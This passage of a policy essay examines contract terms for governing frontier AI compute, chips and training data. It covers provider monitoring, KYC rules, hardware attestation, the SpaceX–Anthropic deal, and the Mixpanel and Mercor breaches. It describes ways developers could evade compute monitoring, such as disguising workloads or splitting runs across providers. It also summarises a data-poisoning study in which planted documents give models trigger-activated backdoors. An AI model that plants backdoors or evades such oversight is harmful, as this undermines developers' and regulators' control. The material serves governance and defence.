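The regulators' strongest sanction in nuclear power and aviation was to stop the buyer from operating. ASN delayed EDF's reactors until it had the results it wanted, and the United States temporarily grounded every 737 MAX 9 in its territory. A bank supervisor would find this much harder, because ordering a bank to leave its cloud provider at once could cause the interruption to payments that the supervisor wanted to prevent. The ECB's priorities for 2027 to 2029 therefore include a review of banks' dependence on cloud providers. Libnanews reports that the review will examine how banks would keep critical functions running, or restore them, if a provider could no longer supply the service.

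## Contracts for the computing power behind frontier AI

European banks rent computing from a few large cloud companies, and the law requires them to include inspection rights in those contracts. Frontier AI developers rent from some of the same companies, but in their case the cloud company may need to check on the customer. A developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to train its most capable models, so the firms that supply the chips could in principle ask what they are for and cut off a customer that uses them dangerously.

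The chips change hands several times before a developer uses them. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers, which compute providers install in data centres and rent out. The table shows roughly what each kind of seller can learn, demand and stop.

| Seller | What it can learn | What it can demand | What it can stop |
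|---|---|---|---|
| Chip or server maker | Who ordered, where the goods went, who asks for repairs | A named end user, a stated use, a promise not to resell | Future deliveries, repairs and software updates |
| Owner of a data-centre building | Who the tenant is and how much power it draws | Compliance with the lease | Access to the site, as far as the lease allows |
| Compute provider | Who pays, how many chips they use, for how long and how hard | Compliance with an acceptable-use policy, answers to KYC questions | One service, an account or the whole contract |

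### Chips after delivery

A chip seller has the most power over a buyer before it ships the chips. American export rules also give it a reason to question buyers, because its most advanced chips need a licence to go to China and it can face penalties for ignoring signs of diversion. Once the chips arrive, the buyer owns them, and a seller that discovers a broken promise may have to sue in another country over hardware it can no longer find.

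Privity makes end-use terms harder to enforce, because Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which may sell to a distributor, which may sell to a reseller. Every sales contract in the chain therefore needs a flow-down clause that passes the terms on to the next buyer.

Some buyers lie about where the hardware is going. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice said they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that disguised the goods and their destination. Earlier that year, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with defrauding suppliers of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Two of them had allegedly assured a supplier that the servers would go only to the authorised end user. Officials said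 the servers had gone on to Malaysia, and that they did not know whether the servers had stayed there.

Prosecutors acted in this case, as they did in the case of SPI's aluminium. But a seller could detect this kind of fraud more easily than most, because servers are large and have serial numbers. Suppose a buyer has moved 200 of its 1,000 servers abroad, and the contract lets the seller inspect 20 chosen at random. The chance that at least one of the 20 is missing is about 99 percent (1 − 0.8²⁰). The buyer could still cheat by swapping labels, so the inspector would need to switch the machines on and read the numbers from the chips.

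Software licences can give a chip maker some control over its chips after it has sold them. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for the software that runs its GeForce consumer cards to forbid most uses in data centres. Its motive was probably commercial, since its data-centre chips cost far more, but a licence could restrict dangerous uses in the same way. An owner who is willing to break the licence can keep running an old version, so these restrictions work best against companies that need updates and have a reputation to lose.

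### What a provider can do under a cloud contract

A compute provider keeps the hardware, so it can cut off a customer's access without having to recover any equipment. Its usual legal basis is an acceptable-use policy. Amazon Web Services' policy, for example, bans illegal or fraudulent use, use that encourages violence or other serious harm, and attacks on other people's systems. Amazon may investigate suspected violations and remove or disable anything that violates the policy.

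Providers wrote terms like these mainly to stop spam, hacking and illegal content. They cover cyberattacks much better than the lawful but careless training of a powerful model. A developer that skips its own safety tests may not breach any of the terms, and the provider may have no way of knowing that the tests were skipped.

A clause for frontier training would have to be more specific. It could require a developer to notify the provider before starting a training run above a certain size, to name the tests it will complete, and to stop if a test produces a specified result. The provider could then suspend the training run while leaving the developer's existing products online. Without an agreed trigger, the provider has to argue about the meaning of "harm" with a customer that may be paying it billions of dollars.

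*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. Providers would secure models against theft, keep records of large customers' computing, verify who those customers are and some of what they do, and enforce rules by restricting access. The paper proposes these as legal duties that support regulators, but a provider could take on much of this work by contract. Airlines and banks already do similar work. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away, and banks keep records and block suspicious payments.

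### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

A provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without opening its files. It has to know who rented which chips and for how long to send a bill, and it collects basic technical data on how customers use the hardware to keep the data centre running. Heim and colleagues argue that such information, most of which providers already have, can reveal two things that matter for safety. These are the type of workload, such as training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has consumed.

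A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them because they must keep combining their results. When a developer instead runs a finished model for the public, demand varies with the time of day, and smaller groups of chips can answer separate requests. A provider that sees 50,000 chips working at a steady rate day and night, all exchanging data, can reasonably suspect a training run.

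But a customer could disguise the pattern, for instance by adding pointless work or changing how the chips communicate. Heim and colleagues say that resistance to such evasion still needs research. They also point out that a provider can't currently verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

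So a provider may be able to tell that a developer has carried out a very large training run, but not whether it did so carefully. In the inspection model, d is fairly high for the size of a training run and close to zero for its safety.

### Counting the operations

The amount of computing is a matter of multiplication. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of their maximum. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, which gives

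100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this run would use about 31 times that many. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about a third of the run's total. At this rate, the customer would cross the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about 29. Both laws put the resulting duties on the developer. The provider's estimate would be a valuable check on what the developer reports.

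The provider may not know the 40 percent figure exactly. If the true figure were 20 percent, the total would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and if it were 50 percent, about 3.9 × 10²⁶. Either total is over both thresholds, so a rough estimate is enough for a run this large. For a run close to a threshold, the provider would need measurements from the chips.

A harder problem is that the thresholds apply to a single model, while the bill covers everything the customer did. If the developer used those 90 days to train ten models of equal size, each would have taken 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The developer might also have spent half the time serving its own customers. To tell these cases apart, the provider has to classify the workload as well as count the operations.

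A customer could also avoid detection by splitting the work between providers. If four companies each supplied a quarter of the computing for the original run, each would see about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and might conclude that the customer had stayed below 10²⁶. Training one model across distant data centres is technically awkward but possible. Providers could help expose such splitting by sharing their totals with a regulator or a trusted third party, as nuclear utilities share audits, but their contracts with customers would have to allow it.

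### SpaceX and Anthropic

By May 2026 SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and with it Colossus, a group of data centres around Memphis. On 6 May Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it would use all the capacity of the first of these, Colossus 1, which held more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies that take the right steps to ensure their AI is good for humanity. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) records that he also said SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity", which is the kind of right a safety-minded provider might want.

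Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm. According to *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), the term was not in the press release, and it was unclear whether the contract contained it.

The companies' later disclosures describe a different right, which either side can use without giving a reason. The terms also changed several times.

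| Date in 2026 | Source | Monthly fee at full capacity | How the deal can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early May | Musk on X | Not stated | SpaceX may reclaim the computing if the AI harms humanity |
| 20 May | SpaceX's share-offering documents | $1.25 billion | Either party gives 90 days' notice |
| 28 May | Musk on X | Not stated | After 180 days, either party gives 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | After three months, either party gives 90 days' notice |
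| 26 October | Anthropic's share-offering documents | About $3.1 billion | After January or March 2027, depending on the agreement, either party gives 90 days' notice |

The May terms come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) and from the filing passage that Willison reproduced. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June and October versions. The passages that these accounts quote from either company's filings cover price, capacity, duration and notice, and none mentions a right to reclaim computing power because of harm.

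The contracts may still contain such a clause, because a prospectus only summarises them. On 29 May the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. SpaceX answered that it didn't have to, since they were ordinary business contracts and it did not substantially depend on them. So the only public evidence for the harm clause is Musk's post. If the clause exists, outsiders can't tell how it defines harm, who decides, or how quickly SpaceX could act.

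### What a 90-day exit can do for safety

A right to leave for any reason includes leaving for safety reasons, so SpaceX would not have to prove that Claude had harmed anyone or argue over definitions. Musk could privately ask Anthropic for a particular safeguard and give notice if he didn't get it.

But a developer that received notice over a dangerous training run could finish the run in the 90 days before it lost the chips. SpaceX's June prospectus put the capacity at about 325,000 chips, which on the same assumptions as before could perform about 10²⁷ operations in that time, ten times California's threshold. In an emergency, SpaceX would need a right to suspend access immediately, which the notice clause doesn't provide.

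The October changes delayed the earliest exit further. According to Cape Fear Advisors' account of Anthropic's registration statement, the two agreements can't be cancelled until their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Cancelling then takes 90 days' notice, so the earliest possible exits fall between April and June 2027. Under the June terms, either company could have left by early November 2026.

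Both companies had business reasons for these terms. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short lease, according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", but said SpaceX might need the computing back if supplies became very tight. SpaceX also cited the exit clause in its answer to the SEC, arguing that a contract either side could end on 90 days' notice, without adverse contractual consequences, was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

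These reasons are the most likely to determine how SpaceX uses the clause. A developer that loses access to chips because their owner wants them for something else learns nothing about safety. If SpaceX did cite harm, Anthropic and the public would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

SpaceX's contract with Google shows how precisely companies can write the terms that matter to them. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a deal for about 110,000 chips at $920 million a month from October 2026. SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it missed that date and a further month's grace, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. A safety clause could work the same way, with a named test, a deadline, a period to fix the problem and a remedy short of termination.

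Anthropic could have used the deal to make demands of SpaceX. Willison notes that the gas turbines powering Colossus first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls because the company had classed them as temporary. A customer taking a data centre's whole capacity is in a good position to insist on permits and emissions records.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft has cut off some services to a powerful customer. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company began a review with an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had "ceased and disabled"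 a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

Smith said the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it used in the Netherlands. This gives some support to Heim and colleagues' claim that a provider can learn useful things from information it already holds.

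But Microsoft had held most of those records all along. In May 2025, after an earlier review, it said it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Billing data can confirm a suspicion about a customer more easily than it can raise one, and Microsoft learned what to look for only from journalists with sources inside the unit.

The suspension came 50 days after the article. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of publication and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft couldn't make a rival enforce the same policy. It also kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. Because the suspension was partial, Microsoft had less to lose by enforcing its policy, which perhaps made enforcement more likely, but the customer also had less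 to lose.

This single case involved surveillance, not the training of a frontier model, but it shows that a large company will sometimes act against an important customer when it faces public criticism and staff protests. That fits Mayer and Gereffi's point about famous brands.

### Know-your-customer rules

Banks have to check who their customers are, and the United States came close to requiring the same of compute providers. An executive order of October 2023 called for providers to alert the government when foreign customers trained models that could help with malicious cyber activity. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put this into effect. According to Lu (2025) in *Compute Monitoring*, a report would have disclosed the existence of the training run and the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

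President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule kept part of its basis because it also rested on an order from his first term, but Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. The rule covered only foreign customers, although Heim and colleagues had recommended extending it to American customers that use computing at frontier scale.

Export law fills part of the gap. In May 2025 the Commerce Department published warning signs of chip diversion for exporters. It also warned compute providers that they may need a licence if they know a customer based in China or certain other countries will use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Because this duty depends on knowledge, it can discourage providers from finding out how customers will use the chips. A contract can counter this by requiring the customer to state who owns it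 and how it will use the chips, and to report any change. A false answer would then be a breach, even if the provider had asked nothing further.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks help most with customers the provider doesn't know, such as a shell company that rents chips for a banned firm or opens several accounts to hide the size of a project. They add little when the customer is as well known as Anthropic. Musk's own check, by his account, was to spend a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff learning how they try to make Claude good for humanity, and he said he was impressed. Another provider would find it hard to repeat that check or compare its result with those of other checks.

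### The privacy objection

Developers rent computing on the understanding that the provider won't read their data. Lu explains that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data. Customers of Amazon and Microsoft can keep the keys, so the provider can't read what it stores. All three offer confidential computing, in which the chip processes data inside a sealed environment that the provider's staff can't open. Company policies also restrict when employees may look at customer data.

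Lu worries that a government could turn compute monitoring into a back door. Under the draft American rule, providers would have reported on models according to their capabilities, but the rule did not explain how to determine those capabilities. A provider might have to inspect training data or the model itself. Lu argues that forcing such an inspection could be an unconstitutional search, and that forcing a provider to build tools to break its customers' encryption would be compelled speech. She thinks reporting objective measurements, such as processing power used or the length of a training run, is probably lawful.

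The line she draws is close to the one Heim and colleagues draw for technical reasons, and all the figures in the calculation above fall on the permitted side of it. A provider can multiply chips by hours without seeing anyone's data, so the privacy objection has little force against that calculation, though it has much more against a duty to judge whether a model is dangerous.

These constitutional limits apply to the government, so a private contract mostly avoids them. But Lu warns that courts may treat a provider as the government's agent if it has no independent reason to monitor its customers. She also finds that whether accepting a provider's terms counts as consent to a search depends on how clear and specific those terms are. A general right to monitor is therefore riskier than a clause that lists the measurements the provider will take, how long it will keep them and who may see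 them. Such a clause would also reassure customers with legitimate secrets.

### Sellers that are rivals or investors

SpaceX sells computing to Anthropic and also makes Grok, which competes with Claude. If it reclaimed the chips, it could use them to train its own models. Willison called this a new form of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic also warns in its risk factors that its major cloud providers compete with it through their own models and might favour those products in pricing or access to computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

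A provider that competes with the developer may know better than anyone else what a dangerous training run looks like, but it also gains from finding one. The parties could remove much of that gain by contract. An outside panel could decide whether the developer had broken a safety term, and the provider could agree to wait a year before using any chips it took back for its own models. If the provider still wanted to suspend the developer under those conditions, its claim of a breach would be more believable.

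Suppliers that invest in their customers have the opposite bias. Google and Amazon both rent computing power to Anthropic and own shares in it, and the chip maker AMD agreed in July 2026 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal to supply it. If one of them cut Anthropic off, it would lose a customer and damage its own investment. Investors can also exert influence in other ways, but thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

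### Dependence on a few customers

In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. If SpaceX ended the agreements, it would lose about $37 billion a year at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, unless it found another tenant.

SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find a replacement customer because advanced computing was scarce. If that is right, cutting off Anthropic would cost SpaceX much less than Anthropic's share of its revenue suggests. If a new customer began paying the same price after two months, SpaceX would lose about $6.2 billion. If the shortage ended and the chips stood idle for a year, it would lose the whole $37 billion. A provider's willingness to enforce safety terms may therefore vary with the market for chips, regardless of how dangerous the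 customer is.

Anthropic has prepared for losing a supplier. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that its commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, totaled about $900.9 billion in November 2026. The SpaceX agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion, make up about 13 percent of that total. Because they end in 2029 and others run much longer, SpaceX probably supplies a larger share of the computing that Anthropic uses in 2027. Losing SpaceX would hurt Anthropic, but providers would have much more influence if they all enforced the same terms, as buyers that share a supplier would.

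The longer contracts make the developer dependent too. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owes about $450 billion over seven to ten years under cloud agreements, most of which it can't cancel. It must spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". A developer that has to pay for idle chips has a strong reason to keep them busy, which may make it slower to pause a training run over a safety concern. A contract could reduce that pressure by letting the developer postpone payment during a pause that an independent tester recommended.

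### Developers that run their own data centres

Contracts with computing providers can't restrain a developer that supplies its own computing power. Google and Meta train models in data centres they own, and SpaceX has continued to train Grok at Colossus II. Their chip suppliers and electricity companies know roughly how much capacity they have, but no provider sells them computing by the hour and monitors how they use it.

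IBTimes UK describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated facilities that other companies operate for it. This lets it contract separately for the building and the hardware. Depending on how the contracts divide the work, the company running the site might know how much power the chips draw but little about what they compute.

Heim and colleagues anticipated this and want the same duties to apply to computing that a company provides to itself, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its use internal. Imposing those duties would require a law. A company could promise its shareholders or customers that it will keep such records, but it would then be auditing itself, as SPI did.

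### Proof from the hardware

Chips could supply some of the evidence that neither the developer nor the provider can be trusted to give honestly. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key that its maker built in. It works roughly like this:

1. The developer loads its program into the chip's sealed environment.
2. The chip computes a short code, or hash, from the program. Changing the program even slightly would change the hash.
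3. The chip signs the hash, along with a description of its own settings.
4. The provider or another outsider checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the hash with that of a program both sides have approved.

The outsider learns that a genuine chip ran the approved program, without seeing the data it processed. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing of this kind may eventually let customers prove more detailed facts about a workload, such as whether they ran a particular evaluation, while keeping their data secret. This would also partly answer Lu's objection, because nobody would have to break the encryption.

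Attestation could also improve the count of operations. If each chip kept a signed record of its work for a given model, a developer could add up the records from four providers and show a regulator the total. In the example where each provider saw 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 3.1 × 10²⁶. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could help detect smuggled chips by estimating which country a chip is in, partly from how long it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, but a sales contract could require them to.

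Contract clauses cannot fix some of this method's limits. A signed record covers only the chips in the scheme, so a developer could do its riskiest work on other chips. Everyone has to trust the chip maker to protect its keys, and an attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to extract secrets from it. Even a genuine record can prove very little. If a developer runs a weak safety test on an approved chip, the hardware will confirm that the test took place, but someone who understands the model still has to judge whether it was the right test.

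## Contracts with data suppliers and outside testers

A compute provider can estimate how much training a developer does, but it usually can't see the training data. The developer may not know much about the data either, because it buys or copies far more text than anyone could read.

Publishers license their archives of books, journals and news. Web-data brokers copy pages from the public internet, remove duplicates and pass on the result. Labelling firms pay people to write, rank or correct examples. Other companies build training tasks, such as an imitation office program in which a model can practise, and a way to score its work. Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to help train models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

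Data suppliers can't all make the same promises. A publisher usually knows which articles it owns. A broker with a billion web pages can't know who wrote each one, or whether someone altered it before the broker copied it. A labelling firm knows whom it hired, but may not know where its workers found the text they submitted.

### Warranties and indemnities

In a provenance warranty for training data, the supplier might state that it collected the data lawfully, has the right to license it for training, and has given the developer a complete list of sources. The warranty often comes with an indemnity, in which the supplier promises to cover the developer's losses if someone outside the contract sues the developer over the data.

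A supplier's lawyer will probably want to add "to the best of its knowledge" to the warranty and cap the indemnity. The first change matters a lot, because a broker that never checks its sources can honestly sign a warranty limited to what it knows. A developer that accepts this wording should also require the supplier to describe its checks and promise to carry them out.

Plaintiffs suing Mercor allege that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims. But any firm that pays professionals to write training data runs this risk, since a lawyer hired to write a realistic merger agreement may be tempted to reuse one from a former employer. A warranty would let the developer claim its losses from the supplier, but the developer would still have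 a model that had learned from the document. Removing one document's influence from a model is much harder than replacing a faulty physical part.

The liability cap determines how much the indemnity is worth. Suppose a firm sells $2 million of data and caps its liability at that amount. If the owner of some copied material wins $20 million from the developer, the developer bears $18 million. Even without a cap, the firm may not have the money to pay. In November 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the labelling firm Sama was winding down and selling its assets. A customer with a claim on a firm in that position would have to wait with the other creditors. The customer could have protected itself by requiring the supplier to carry insurance or by holding back part of the price for a few years.

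An audit right lets the developer examine a supplier's licences, source lists, workers' contracts and security. But when a labelling firm serves several rivals, one customer's auditors might see the instructions another customer gave the firm's workers. A pooled audit, in which a neutral outsider inspects the firm on behalf of several customers, would suit this industry better. Banks use pooled audits of cloud companies for much the same reason.

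### Why a sample can miss a planted document

A laboratory can find a weak piece of aluminium by stretching it, but a document can look harmless by itself and do damage only when a model trains on it. For example, an attacker can plant documents that train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. Security researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

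In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents an attacker needs to create a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 planted documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training data, but the extra clean data did not dilute the effect. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model.

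Suppose 250 planted documents sit among 100 million, and an inspector reads 100,000 chosen at random. That is one document in a thousand, so each planted document has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping the sample. The chance of drawing even one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The inspector would have to read nearly 1.2 million documents to raise the chance of finding a planted one to 95 percent. At a minute each, that would take one person about ten years. The aluminium buyer in the earlier example needed only 60 lots to reach 95 percent because one lot in 20 was bad, whereas only one document in 400,000 is bad here. The inspector also has to recognise a bad document when reading it. If inspectors recognise half the planted documents they read, the 22 percent chance falls to about 12 percent.

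Software can scan all 100 million documents, which partly solves the sampling problem. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of planted documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good ones. It would flag 225 planted documents and about 100,000 good ones. The developer could discard them all without sorting them and lose only 0.1 percent of its data. That would leave 25 planted documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment. An attacker who expected the filter would have to plant ten times as many. A filter could probably spot the gibberish in these documents, but fluent text written to look ordinary would be much harder to catch.

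Labelling firms' deliveries are easier to inspect than web text because they are smaller. Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, the further training a model receives after learning from the bulk of its data. They made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. If 250 were hidden among 50,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 would have a more than 99 percent chance of including at least one. A developer with a limited budget for human inspectors should therefore probably spend it on fine-tuning data and use software to check web text.

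The paper points out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, although researchers know less about how practical this would be. There are other reasons not to treat 250 as a universal threshold. A model that produces gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and 13 billion parameters is small for a frontier model. In another of the experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But the results undermine the idea that a large enough dataset will make a bad supplier's contribution harmless.

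### Clauses on process and custody

Since a buyer can't establish the quality of a huge dataset by looking at it, the contract has to govern how the supplier makes and handles it. For example, a supplier could agree to:

- record where and when it collected each document, and keep the original copy
- list the people and accounts that can add or change data
- compute a hash of every batch when it changes hands, so that a later alteration shows
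- run an agreed filter and discard whatever it flags
- tell the buyer before it starts using a new source or subcontractor
- put the same duties into its contracts with the firms that supply it.

An auditor can check most of these, much as inspectors could check for the pollution-control equipment on oil tankers.

Custody records also help after something has gone wrong. Suppose the 100 million documents arrive in 1,000 equal batches, and the supplier discovers that an intruder used one worker's account. If the log shows that the account accessed four batches, the developer can set aside and examine those 400,000 documents, whereas without the log it would have to suspect all 100 million.

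A hash can't show that a document was clean when the supplier first recorded it. If an attacker edits a web page before the broker copies it, every later record will match the altered page. A dishonest supplier that controls the records can also falsify them, as SPI did with its test certificates. The buyer should receive the hashes as the supplier makes them, so that nobody can rewrite the history before an audit.

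### Mixpanel's notice to OpenAI

Mixpanel supplied OpenAI with web analytics, which track how people use a site, rather than training data. Its breach still illustrates what a notification duty has to specify. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company detected a campaign of "smishing", or phishing by text message, on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says that Mixpanel became aware of an intruder on 9 November, told OpenAI it was investigating, and shared the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

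OpenAI doesn't give the date of Mixpanel's first message, so outsiders can't judge whether it came promptly. The 16-day wait for the data is easier to criticise, because OpenAI needed the dataset to work out whose names, email addresses and approximate locations the intruder might have taken. A supplier can satisfy a duty to "notify without delay" with a nearly empty message, so a contract could set two deadlines, say 48 hours for the first notice and seven days for a copy of the affected data, which would have given OpenAI the data by 16 November.

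OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its services and stopped using the company. It also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for all of them. OpenAI doesn't mention relying on any contract term, and it may not have needed one, because a customer that can easily buy analytics elsewhere can just leave.

### Mercor and its customers

Mercor was harder to replace and held more valuable information. The attack on it began several tiers down its supply chain. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a hacking group called TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained the credentials of a LiteLLM maintainer. The group used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. Mercor was one of thousands of companies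 affected.

Mercor was Meta's tier-one supplier, and LiteLLM was tier two. A flow-down clause in Meta's contract could bind Mercor, but it would have been hard to extend to LiteLLM, which is open-source. Anyone can download open-source software without negotiating a contract, and its licence usually disclaims responsibility for faults.

The Next Web's date for the malicious versions, 27 March 2026, is probably wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that LiteLLM had added scripts for finding them by 25 March, and Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) puts the intruder's access to its systems between 24 and 30 March.

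| | Mixpanel | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 8 or 9 November 2025 | Date not given; intruder had access 24–30 March 2026 |
| First notice to those affected | Date not given | Email to its experts in early April |
| Details of the affected data | To OpenAI on 25 November | To the experts on 25 June |
| Customers' response | OpenAI ended its use of Mixpanel | Meta paused its work; OpenAI investigated but carried on |

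Mercor took 87 days after the intruder's access ended to tell its experts by letter which of their personal information the intruder had downloaded. Mercor says that the review took time and had to be accurate. That is reasonable for the final list, but a contract could require a provisional warning about the kinds of data at risk, so that the experts could protect their bank accounts in the meantime.

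Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that another hacking group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. The developers were probably more worried about their own secrets. Mercor's systems may have held the developers' rules for selecting data, instructions for labelling it, and training strategies. Because several rivals used the same supplier, one breach could expose all of them.

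Neither Nolan nor The Next Web reports when Mercor told each customer or what its contracts required. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, which left it free to return, and a spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated, but it had dropped Mixpanel after a breach in which the intruder took no chats, passwords or payment details. The facts of the breaches differed, and Mercor may have given OpenAI private assurances. But the simplest explanation is that a developer can replace an analytics company more easily than a firm with thousands of doctors and lawyers working on its models.

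By July, Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, according to the headline of Dina's article. Mercor was nonetheless in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation of the previous October. The talks could have failed, and investors may have known things that the public didn't. Still, a supplier has little reason to fear that remedy if its valuation doubles despite the loss of a famous customer. In the inspection model, L would have been larger for Mercor if its customers had agreed in advance to suspend it together.

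### What a certificate and a waiting period would have done

According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said on its website that it was certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two common information security standards. Around the time of the attack, an anonymous author accused Delve, a company that helps firms obtain such certificates, of issuing fake reports. Delve denied this and said that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports. Dholakia, who runs LiteLLM, says in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that it is now seeking recertification with another compliance company and looking for independent auditors.

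None of this proves that LiteLLM's certificates were false, or that a better audit would have protected Mercor. The attackers published the malicious versions with a maintainer's real credentials, so a customer who checked whether the software came from the official source would have found that it did.

A simpler clause in Meta's contract, requiring Mercor to wait three days before installing any new version of outside software, might have helped more. The malicious versions were online for roughly 40 minutes, according to The Next Web, and Nolan says they were removed within hours of discovery, so with that wait Mercor would probably not have installed them. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, since delaying them leaves a known vulnerability open. LiteLLM later published checksums, a form of hash, for the versions it had audited. A supplier can check its own copies against them,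 and its customer can ask to see the result.

### Terms for the people who label the data

Mercor does not tell its contractors whose AI they are training, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, which cites New York Magazine. Shifts can be very long, and contracts often end without warning. The plaintiffs described by PYMNTS also allege that Mercor monitored its contractors' computers and shared the data with clients.

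A developer can use a labelling contract to limit workers' hours, require notice before termination and protect their privacy, as clothing brands do for factory workers. These terms benefit the developer as well as the workers. Someone twelve hours into a shift is more likely to approve a bad example, and someone who may lose the job tomorrow has little reason to report a colleague who is pasting in stolen text.

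Secrecy makes this worse, because a worker who doesn't know which developer the work is for can't warn it. The contract could set up a reporting line run by an outsider, who would know which developer to tell without revealing its name to the worker. It should also forbid retaliation and let workers enforce that ban themselves, since *Doe v. Wal-Mart* showed that workers can do little to enforce a promise made to someone else. The supplier may object that a reporting line gives confidential projects another way to leak. The contract can partly address this by limiting what the outsider may record.

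### Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act

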